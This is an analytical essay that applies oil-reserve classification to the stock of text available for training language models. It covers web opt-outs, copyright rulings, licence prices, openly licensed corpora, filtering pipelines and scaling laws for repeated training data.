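Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 on a filtered corpus of 15 trillion tokens. It had collected the text, its pipeline worked and it had paid for the training, so the corpus easily meets the technical and financial conditions. The legal condition is harder to meet, because much web text is under copyright and a developer's right to use it may depend on the outcome of lawsuits.

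That doubt is about permission, so it belongs on the vertical axis, and an evaluator cannot deal with it by listing the copyrighted pages as "possible reserves". A better solution is to divide the corpus into two projects, one for text with clear rights and one for text whose use is in dispute. If a court ruled against the developer, the disputed text would move to contingent resources, even though the developer had already trained on it. A cautious evaluator might put it there before any ruling.

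Rejected web text is the largest known quantity of text that developers can already reach. About 300 trillion to 460 trillion tokens of the indexed web fail the filters, based on estimates by Villalobos and colleagues. Under the PRMS, a quantity counts as a contingent resource only if someone could apply a project to it with established technology or technology under development. No such project exists for spam and garbled pages, so they don't qualify, even though filters could improve.

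Text just below a filter's threshold is a better candidate for the contingent category. If a developer is testing a new filter, or software that repairs badly extracted pages, the text covered by the test should count as contingent until a trial succeeds. The PRMS similarly lets new methods of extracting oil add to reserves only after a favourable response from a pilot or from part of the installed project. Developers followed roughly this sequence when they came to accept filtered web text as a match for curated collections.

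Books under copyright are a clear case of contingent resources. Libraries and publishers know that the books exist, and the technology to scan and transcribe them is established, but the developer lacks permission to use them at an acceptable price. The books belong in "development pending" while the developer is negotiating with a publisher, and in "on hold" if talks have stalled. An agreement with one publisher moves only that publisher's books into reserves, which is consistent with how the SEC treats partly approved developments.

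An expiring licence affects text differently from oil. Oil takes years to extract, so Shell had to leave out what it could not pump before its licence expired. A developer can copy and train on an entire archive within a short licence, so the whole archive counts until the licence ends. If the developer then loses the right to train new models on the text, the quantity drops to zero at once.

Each year, the private messages sent on Meta's apps alone contain about half as much text as the indexed web. If an app encrypts messages so that only the people in the conversation can read them, no outside pipeline can extract the text, so it is classified as unrecoverable.

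A platform that stores readable messages has the text and may have the technology to train on them, but it also needs a legal basis and public acceptance. The PRMS lists social acceptance among the possible contingencies, and its "development not viable" class suits a quantity that nobody currently plans to use. Evaluators record such quantities so that they will notice the opportunity if conditions change greatly. A rival developer would also need access to the platform, so its chance of developing the same messages is even lower.

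Archives can hold contingent or prospective resources. A catalogued collection counts as discovered once a trial has turned sample pages into accurate text, and the collection's text is a contingent resource while it still depends on funding and permission. Text in unexamined boxes is a prospective resource, because the boxes might contain letters, duplicate forms or pages too damaged to read. Pg is the chance that the boxes hold a significant amount of useful text, and Pd is the chance that, if they do, someone would pay to scan and transcribe it. If Pg were 50% and Pd 10%, the chance of commerciality would be 5%.

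### "Proven reserves" under the PRMS

Ferguson and Levin support their claim of vast "proven reserves" with estimates that between 96% and 99.8% of online data is out of reach of search engines. The hidden data would then be between 24 and about 500 times as large as the accessible data. Both estimates count all existing data of every kind, whether or not it could be used for training.

Their examples fall into several PRMS classes, and hardly any would be proved reserves. Paywalled journalism is a contingent resource because its use depends on a licence. Company databases, legal documents and medical records are contingent resources where the owner and the law might allow training, though much of this material has no active project. Unexamined archives are prospective resources. The unrecorded hand movements of surgeons have no class because, unlike undrilled oil, they leave nothing to recover.

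Some of the data they mention could reasonably count as reserves. OpenAI had signed agreements for access to the archives of the Associated Press and Shutterstock, so it could count any text those agreements covered that it planned to use. Ferguson and Levin may still be right that higher spending will turn much more contingent data into reserves, but that is a forecast about future projects, and calling the data "proven" treats the forecast as if it had already come true.

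A proposal from IFP, a US policy institute, starts from an even larger total. It compares the 180 to 200 zettabytes that the world has digitised with the few hundred terabytes used to train a leading model, and concludes that AI has an access problem but no real scarcity of data. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the first figure is several hundred million times the second. Access is a contingency, and the proposal offers a technique for addressing it, called attribution-based control. That technique is still under development, so data that depend on it would be contingent resources at best. To count even as contingent, the data would also have to be recoverable, and a count of bytes doesn't show how much of the total would teach a language model anything.

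### Where the mapping breaks down

Text has no single market price. A developer may pay nothing for a web page and a large sum for an archive of similar length. Oil from different fields varies in quality, but sellers can price it against public benchmarks, so the US rule can require every company to use a twelve-month average price. The US definition of proved reserves therefore cannot be applied in full to text, except perhaps where a contract fixes the price. The PRMS can still be used because it lets each company use its own forecasts.

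The quality of text also depends on the language and purpose of the model and on what data the developer already has, whereas a refinery can measure the density and sulphur content of crude oil without knowing the buyer's other supplies. A collection of Chinese legal judgments might be worth a lot to a company building a Chinese legal assistant and almost nothing to one building an English coding tool. Naming the developer in the project accounts for this difference, but the resulting figure applies only to that developer.

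This limits what the mapping can contribute to a global forecast. Oil & Gas Journal's *Review suggests draft SPE PRMS 2017 unfit for public resource reporting* raised a similar objection about oil. It argued that the PRMS was designed to help companies manage their own exploration projects and was never meant for public reporting, although governments and stock exchanges had since adopted it for that. Using it to estimate a worldwide total for text would take it even further from its original purpose.

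The most serious problem is that several developers can count the same text as reserves. When oil companies share a field, each reports only the share to which it is entitled, so no barrel is counted twice. Ten AI developers, however, can each hold a complete copy of the same web pages. If those pages contained 15 trillion unique tokens and each developer reported them all, the reports would add up to 150 trillion. An estimator who wants an industry total has to compare the collections and count each text once. That total would still overstate what any one developer could use, because some of the text would be licensed exclusively to competitors.

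## Permission and price

Text counts as a reserve only while a developer is allowed to use it at a price worth paying. A website owner can withdraw that permission by editing one file, and a single court ruling can change the legal status of millions of books. Such changes move tokens between reserves and contingent resources without changing the amount of text in place.

### How much of the web opts out

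Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. Crawlers can choose whether to obey it. The files date from the 1990s, but few owners used them to block AI companies' crawlers until August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey them.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains in three public training corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). About 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of the domains that all three corpora share. For each domain, they collected monthly archived copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one AI developer or web archive from the whole site.

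By that measure, the restricted share of all tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024, and from under 3% to 20–33% among the largest domains. These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only a competitor. Among C4's largest domains, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, while sites holding 4.1% blocked Meta.

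Terms of service are much stricter. Between 45% and 55% of the tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use. Most crawlers ignore these terms, though site owners may be able to enforce them in court.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt files would restrict another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025, and the forecast held up fairly well. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) checked FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of English educational web pages, against the robots.txt files of January 2025. Removing every site that had opted out cut the corpus by 8%. Some of the same researchers built Apertus, a Swiss family of language models. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that removing opted-out sites cut English text from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, and text in other languages from 47 trillion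 to 45 trillion.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found a higher figure in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens they sampled from before 2024 came from domains that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. But they sampled only the million most visited sites, and popular sites block crawlers more often. In September 2025, 10.6% of those million sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand.

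If 8% of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web became off limits, developers would lose 8 trillion tokens. With datasets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, developers would exhaust the stock about five weeks sooner. If courts enforced terms of service against half the stock, developers would lose 50 trillion tokens and run out nine or ten months sooner. Both calculations assume that the whole indexed web has the same share of restricted text as these corpora.

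The lost text also seems easy to replace, at least for small models. Fan and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the full corpus and another on the same amount of text from sites that had not opted out. The models averaged 42.5 and 42.8, respectively, on ten general-knowledge tests. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well left the average at 42.6, partly because other sites republish news articles. However, leaving out major medical publishers reduced performance in medicine. Larger models might lose more because they can absorb more detail.

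Opt-outs change the mix of sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) similarly reports that reputable news sites update their robots.txt files to cover new AI crawlers, while misinformation sites mostly leave theirs unchanged.

Common Crawl follows each site's robots.txt at the time of its visit, so its archive still holds old pages from sites that now block it. The Apertus team removes those pages, which in effect moves them from reserves to contingent resources. A developer that keeps them loses only what the sites publish after blocking the crawler, so opt-outs mainly slow the growth of its stock.

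### Paying to crawl

Since July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries more than 16% of internet traffic, has blocked AI crawlers by default. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), site owners welcomed this partly because AI companies send them few visitors. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. By January 2026 nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers.

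*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), which reviews earlier measurements, describes a surge in blocking followed by slower growth, and a small but rising number of sites that invite AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block others. The newspapers' articles can therefore be reserves for OpenAI and contingent resources for its competitors.

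Cloudflare has built a system that answers a crawler's request with a price, though it was still in closed beta in September 2026, according to Lorica (2026) in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*. Lorica also describes an academic publisher that lets AI products look up passages in selected books but doesn't allow training on them. Such a deal adds nothing to training reserves, so an evaluator has to check what a licence permits before counting the text it covers.

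### What the courts have decided

In the United States, most of the dispute is about fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The court gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled the first payments for late November. The settlement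 compensates for past copying and does not license future training.

Alsup's ruling made lawfully bought books a more certain source of training data and pirated books a much less certain one. Anthropic had also bought printed books from resellers, cut out the pages and scanned them. Landymore (2026) explains in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* that US law lets buyers do what they like with their copy of a book, and that Alsup found scanning the books to be fair use. A developer that relies on this ruling can move a book from contingent resources to reserves without asking the publisher.

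Other companies have since started buying books and cutting them up to collect their text, and booksellers now advertise old books as free of AI-written text. Unlike training, collecting text this way destroys a copy of the book. If only a few copies survive, the first developer to buy and cut them up could prevent its competitors from getting the text.

Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on the narrower ground that the authors had presented too little evidence that Meta's training harmed the market for their books. Chhabria added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, so authors with better evidence could win. Neither decision binds other judges, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both depend on the facts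 before each court.

The Third Circuit, the first appeal court to consider the question, sided with the copyright owner on September 29, 2026. It upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence, a legal-research startup, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to train a competing research tool. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the judges saw little that was new in the dispute. They also said that it was not a generative AI case, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the reasoning in pending cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks AI developers should be worried (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants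 Worried*).

The Ross decision weakens a developer's claim to specialist text when the developer's product competes with the publisher's. A company building a legal assistant should therefore be more cautious about booking a legal publisher's commentary as a reserve than a company building a coding tool, even if both hold the same copy. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

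The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work use it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online works can reserve it in machine-readable form. They cannot opt out of mining by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions for scientific research. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

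Under this rule, public pages are a fairly secure source unless the owner has reserved the rights, in which case they are contingent until the owner agrees. An opt-out can therefore have legal force in Europe, even if a US developer might treat it as a request. Lawyers still dispute which signals count as a valid reservation. In practice robots.txt matters most, since fewer than 0.2% of the sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined used the alternative "noai" tag.

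### The price of a million tokens

The settlement's price per book can be turned into a price per token. In a sample of 301 books, Villalobos and colleagues found an average length of 587,352 characters, at 4.15 characters per token:

587,352 ÷ 4.15 = about 141,500 tokens per book

$3,000 ÷ 141,500 × 1,000,000 = about $21,200 per million tokens

By the same measure, the 482,000 books contain about 68 billion tokens, less than a tenth of one percent of the usable indexed web.

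Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying people to write new text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would produce 70 trillion words, or 87.5 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If the bill were $300 billion, which is about $10 an hour, the price would be:

$300 billion ÷ 87.5 trillion × 1,000,000 = about $3,400 per million tokens

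That price is a minimum, because nobody writes useful prose at typing speed all day. At 10 words a minute, it would be about $13,700.

Few licence deals have public prices. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year AI licence at $5,000 a title, to be split equally between author and publisher. That year Reddit told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimate that all the text on Reddit amounts to 600 billion tokens.

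| Basis | Price | Tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's licences, all buyers together | $203 million | 600 billion | $340 |
| Wages for new text, at typing speed | $300 billion | 87.5 trillion | $3,400 |
| *Bartz* settlement | $3,000 a book | 141,500 | $21,200 |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 a book | 141,500 | $35,300 |

These prices are high compared with the cost of computing. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on a million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, at six per parameter per token. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 100 minutes, which costs $5 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. At the settlement's price, the text would cost about 4,000 times as much as one training pass over it.

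A developer can spread the cost of a text over several models, but not over enough of them to close the gap. Buying 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's dataset, would cost about $5 billion at Reddit's price and $318 billion at the settlement's price. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote training data would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. At book prices, only small and unusually valuable collections are likely to pass the commercial test for reserves.

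Buying printed books is far cheaper. If buying and scanning a used copy costs $20, the price is about $140 per million tokens, or 1/150 of the settlement's. As long as developers can rely on Alsup's ruling, they have little reason to pay a publisher thousands of dollars to train on a book they can buy second-hand. If a higher court rejected his reasoning, scanned books would return to contingent resources, and developers would have to license them at whatever price the publishers set.

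### Openly licensed text only

The strictest estimate counts only text that is in the public domain or that its owner has released for anyone to use, change and share. Kandpal and colleagues collected 7.6 terabytes of such text, mostly in English, from 30 sources, including old books, court decisions, patents, research papers and computer code. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering. Common Corpus, a similar collection that covers more languages, holds 7.4 terabytes. The two draw on some of the same kinds of material, so adding their sizes could count some text twice.

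Two trillion tokens is about 2% of the usable indexed web and less than a seventh of Llama 3's dataset. A developer who used only these tokens would already have run out. The shortage is worse outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) combined 41 sources into the largest openly licensed collection of German text, which contains 154.56 billion tokens.

Even this strict case leaves some legal doubt, because people often repost copyrighted work under a false open licence. Kandpal and colleagues left out several large sources for that reason. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a notice may apply to only one image on a page.

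They tested the collection by training two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. On more than half of the benchmarks, the first beat models of similar size and training budget that had been trained on unlicensed text. It did well on knowledge and coding but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the collection has few personal blogs or hobby sites. The second was competitive with Llama 2 and other models of its size, although its training repeated some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B did better than both on most tests, but it had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. The results suggest that open text falls short mainly in quantity and variety.

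Apertus takes a middle position. The team trained its first version on 15 trillion tokens after removing sites that had opted out. The team describes its sources as permissively licensed, but they include FineWeb. Kandpal and colleagues point out that FineWeb's open licence covers the collection, not the pages in it. An evaluator applying the strict standard would exclude most of that text. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept the same policy for the second version, and they acknowledge that models with fully public training data still trail those whose developers release only the finished model.

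### Text on private platforms

The largest known stocks outside the indexed web belong to social networks and messaging services. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. They calculate that developers would run out of data only about a year and a half later even if they could use all of this text.

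They give three reasons to expect much less. First, people wrote the posts and messages without expecting anyone to train AI on them, so using them would seriously violate the writers' privacy and probably bring lawsuits. A model might also reveal personal details to strangers. Second, the quality is probably well below that of web pages. Third, the text belongs to rival companies, so no single training run is likely to include it all.

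Ownership alone considerably reduces the first quadrillion, which is an extrapolation. The direct estimates are about 100 trillion tokens for Facebook, 17 trillion for Twitter and 8 trillion for Instagram. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so it would have about 108 trillion tokens of posts and comments. If between 10% and 40% of those were usable, as on the web, 11 trillion to 43 trillion would remain. The lower quality of social media text suggests the amount would be at the bottom of that range or below it.

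In 2025 Meta began training on public posts by adults in the EU, after offering them a way to object. Meta can now reasonably count those posts as reserves, except those of people who object. For any other developer, the posts remain contingent on Meta's consent.

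## The recovery factor

Even with every permit in place and a good price, an oil company leaves most of a field's oil underground. The recovery factor is the share that it can bring up over the field's whole life:

recovery factor = estimated ultimate recovery ÷ oil initially in place

Estimated ultimate recovery is what the wells have already produced plus what the company still expects them to produce. If a field originally held 400 million barrels and its estimated ultimate recovery is 120 million, the recovery factor is 30%.

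Natural pressure drives some of the oil to the surface. Companies then pump water or gas into the rock to push out more, and in some fields they also inject steam, carbon dioxide or chemicals to help the remaining oil flow. *The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth* (Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs, 2009) cites two estimates of the world average recovery factor, 34% from the International Energy Agency in 2008 and 27% from the oil analyst Jean Laherrère, and advises treating both with caution. Recovery can reach 80% in reservoirs whose rock lets oil through easily.

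Each percentage point added to the world average recovery factor adds about 80 billion barrels, or nearly three years of world production at the 2009 rate. The seven-point difference between the two averages therefore amounts to about 560 billion barrels, or close to twenty years of production.

A percentage point matters for text too. One per cent of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens is about 5 trillion, a third of the dataset that Meta used for Llama 3. But a recovery factor for text has to combine two numbers that have nothing to do with each other. The kept share is the fraction of the text in place that survives cleaning. The repetition multiplier is the number of fresh tokens that each surviving token is worth once a developer has trained on it several times:

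effective tokens = text in place × kept share × repetition multiplier

In the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, the kept share is about a fifth and the multiplier is about three, so the recovery factor, their product, is roughly 60%.

### From a web page to clean text

The best-documented pipeline for turning raw web pages into training text is RefinedWeb's, which *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic et al., 2023) describes stage by stage. The pipeline first checks each page's address against a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, most of them fraudulent or pornographic. It then extracts the main text without the menus, headers, footers and adverts. A language classifier compares short sequences of characters with those typical of 176 languages, and the pipeline drops any page that matches none of them well, along with every page that isn't in English.

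Quality rules then reject pages that are highly repetitive, unusually long or short, or have too many symbols relative to words, which catches much machine-generated spam. Other rules delete single lines, such as navigation buttons and counts of "likes". If these deletions remove more than 5% of a page, the pipeline discards the whole page.

Deduplication is the last stage. The software compares compact fingerprints of pages to find near-copies, cuts passages that appear word for word elsewhere, and removes addresses already found in an earlier crawl.

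| Stage | Share of the crawl left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages | 100% |
| After address check, extraction and language check | 48% |
| After quality rules | 23% |
| After deduplication | about 11% |

The percentages count pages up to the language check and tokens after it, so the last figure is approximate. It also leaves out the text that extraction strips from surviving pages. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a model that extracts and cleans pages in one step. On the paper's test pages, extraction removed 58% of the tokens, and deleting whole pages removed only another 6 percentage points.

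The choice of extraction software greatly affects how many tokens are recovered. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, ran two programs on the same 13 Common Crawl snapshots. Trafilatura, the program used for RefinedWeb, yielded 994 billion tokens after the usual quality rules and deduplication. The other program, jusText, yielded 1,380 billion with the same rules and 1,804 billion without them. The rules also removed 18% of the tokens that a separate quality classifier rated highly. Su and colleagues therefore apply the rules only to pages that their classifiers rate poorly.

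Many recent pipelines add a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a language model grade sample pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the grades. DCLM, another widely used dataset, starts with RefinedWeb's rules and adds its own classifier, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024). The filtering for each dataset removes about 90% of the text, and *FLUX* (2026) reports that filtering like FineWeb-Edu's often keeps less than 10%.

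### What the percentages are percentages of

Published survival rates differ partly because they start from different totals. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 38.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents, about 15%, passed its quality rules and English check. For *CuraWeb* (2026), which uses twelve years of Common Crawl, removing exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, 22% of the original number. A blocklist of web addresses then removed only about 5% of the remaining documents.

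Most of those exact copies are probably repeat visits to the same page. On Common Crawl's 2023 figures, counting each address once would alone have cut the number of captures to 29% of the total. Villalobos and colleagues count distinct pages, so a reserve estimate that multiplied their 510 trillion tokens by RefinedWeb's 11% would remove the repeat visits a second time.

Language causes a similar confusion. In *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers of a small German model started with 2.3 billion documents from one crawl and kept 1.87 million, or 0.08%. Only 19.2 million documents passed the language check, and the pipeline kept 9.7% of those. Older pipelines also lost much of the web to language filters. The filter in *Dolma* (2024), an English corpus, removed 62% of the text by size. Removing English pages from a German corpus does not show that they are worthless, so a kept share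 is informative only if it is measured against text in the languages that the project needs.

### Is 10% to 40% right?

Villalobos and colleagues base their range of 10% to 40% on two results. The first is from RefinedWeb, where they estimate that filtering removed around 30% of the text, although Penedo and colleagues report that it removed about half of the text that reached that stage. The second is from the experiment in which the best model was trained on half of a cleaned dataset. That dataset was a fifth of the original crawl, so the model was trained on about 10% of the crawl.

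They apply the range to deduplicated text, for which it may be too low. After deduplication, Su and colleagues had 4.4 trillion tokens of English web text. They sorted it into twenty quality levels and tested each level by continuing to train a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters, taking a third of the new text from that level. Based on these tests, they graded 70% of the tokens as medium quality or better. A model trained on a mix drawn from the whole collection did about as well as one trained on DCLM, which has less than a quarter as much unique text. That result may be partly due to 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model had rephrased from the originals.

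The forecast, however, multiplies the range by all the text on indexed pages, which nobody has deduplicated. If the average page length includes menus and adverts, as Common Crawl's own plain-text files do, the total also contains text that extraction would strip out. A rough check is possible for English. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens, and about 45% of its pages are in English, which suggests 58 trillion tokens of English. RefinedWeb obtained 5 trillion tokens from the archive and Nemotron-CC 4.4 trillion:

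5 ÷ 58 = 8.6%

4.4 ÷ 58 = 7.6%

Both are below the range. At 8%, the indexed web would yield about 41 trillion unique tokens instead of 100 trillion, and developers would reach the limit about a year sooner. Google's index probably contains fewer copies than Common Crawl, which would raise the share somewhat.

The recovery factor looks much higher for other languages. The non-English data for Apertus, a Swiss model family, started at 47 trillion tokens. If most of that came from Common Crawl, it would be about two-thirds of the archive's non-English text by the same arithmetic. Either the filters for those languages are much looser or the estimate of the non-English stock is too low. For English, 8% is a better-supported central figure than 20%. For the whole web, the evidence doesn't justify narrowing the original range, which should extend below 10%.

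### The repetition law

A developer who has kept 10 trillion tokens can train on them more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of repeating data by training more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. One comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on 178 billion tokens. The first used new text throughout, while the second made four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

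Their law assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ, the passes are worth 1, (1 − δ), (1 − δ)² and so on, and the sum for U unique tokens is close to:

effective tokens = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* equals (1 − δ)/δ. Muennighoff and colleagues found that R* is about 15, which makes each pass worth about a sixteenth less than the previous one. For 16 passes over 10 trillion tokens, R is 15:

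10 + 10 × 15 × (1 − e⁻¹) = 10 + 150 × 0.632 = 104.8 trillion

| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Worth of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 37.2 | 85% |
| 16 | 160 | 104.8 | 38% |
| 40 | 400 | 148.9 | 8% |

The effective total never exceeds U + U·R*, or 160 trillion tokens here, no matter how many passes follow. Going from 16 passes to 40 more than doubles the compute but raises the effective total by less than 50%.

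Villalobos and colleagues put the maximum multiplier from repetition at between 3 and 15. They lowered the top of the range to 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes. Under the law, a multiplier of 3 takes about three passes and one of 5 takes fewer than six.

Besides repeating text, Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into it and found that this could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved no programming. But code is a separate stock with its own limit, so an estimator should list it separately rather than include it in the multiplier for prose.

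### Why the best filter depends on the budget

Under the law, no single kept share is correct for every training run. A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a long run has to repeat it more often. Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu contains only 0.2 trillion unique tokens and DCLM 1 trillion, because about 80% of each dataset is near-copies. Applying the law to these figures shows how the balance between text quality and repetition shifts as a run gets longer. All quantities are in trillions of tokens.

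| Dataset | Unique tokens | Effective tokens in a run of 1 | In a run of 15 | In a run of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| DCLM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, original text only | 4.4 | 1.0 | 14.2 | 54.9 |

In a run of 1 trillion tokens, the three datasets supply nearly the same effective quantity, so the developer should choose the one with the best text. In a run of 15 trillion, each DCLM token would have to improve the model 40% more than a Nemotron-CC token to make up for the repetition, and in a run of 100 trillion, more than three times as much.

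Su and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. With 1 trillion training tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 59.0 on MMLU when most of its text came from a small, high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, and 53.0 when it came from the full dataset. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, they used the full dataset but gave some parts more weight than others. The resulting model scored 70.3, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Su and colleagues tested the long run only indirectly, because they didn't train a model for 15 trillion tokens on the small, high-quality part alone.

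Oil companies also compare costs with returns when deciding how thoroughly to drain a field, so their recovery factors vary with the budget too. In both cases, a larger budget justifies going after poorer material. But unlike an oil company, a developer can start again from the same crawl, using a strict filter for a small model this year and a loose one for a large model next year.

### When repetition does harm

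A model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and acknowledge that their 2023 law, under which another pass always helps a little, doesn't cover it. The law badly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs, so the 40-pass row in the first table of effective tokens is the least reliable.

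Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, deal with overfitting by treating repeated tokens as fresh and then adding a penalty to the loss. In the simplest version of their formula, the penalty is:

P × R × N/U

P is a constant fitted to the results, and N is the number of parameters. The penalty grows with each repeat and with the size of the model relative to its text. They fitted the formula to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, and it described even Muennighoff and colleagues' own results better than the 2023 law did.

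The new law also led to a better choice of model. For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the best choice under the 2023 law is a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs. Under the most detailed version of the new law, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller. Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better.

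Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided formulas for the central measurement. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on both fresh and repeated text and looked up how much fresh text gave the same loss. Tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. With more epochs the average worth of the repeated tokens fell, and it reached one half after this many:

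critical number of epochs = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The result is four or five epochs for a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for one trained on 300. Under the 2023 law, the average falls to one half only after about 25 epochs.

These measurements imply a ceiling well below a factor of 16. Five epochs with repeats at half value give a multiplier of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and ten epochs give 5.5. For a fixed collection of text, Chai and Xiong calculate that the loss stops improving near the critical number, at least for the small models and ratios of about 20 tokens per parameter they examined. The maximum of 5 that Villalobos and colleagues chose in 2024 therefore fits these results better than the law's ceiling does.

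The penalty for repetition also depends on the size of the model. On the same text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed. After four epochs on 1 billion tokens, each repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one to a model with 59 million parameters, but 0.59 to a model with 1 billion parameters. If those values held for 10 trillion tokens, four epochs would be worth 34 trillion and 28 trillion effective tokens respectively, rather than 37 trillion. The higher value is more relevant to large developers, because the smaller model had 17 unique tokens per parameter and the larger model had one.

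In about a quarter of the runs with repeated data that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than if it had stopped after one pass. Nearly all of these runs combined many passes with little text per parameter.

### Training methods that need less text

How much a model overfits depends partly on how it is trained. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. Details that appear in only one text tend to fade, while patterns that recur across many texts remain. The usual strength is 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best strength if computing power were unlimited and text scarce. For their largest models, it was about 30 times the usual value.

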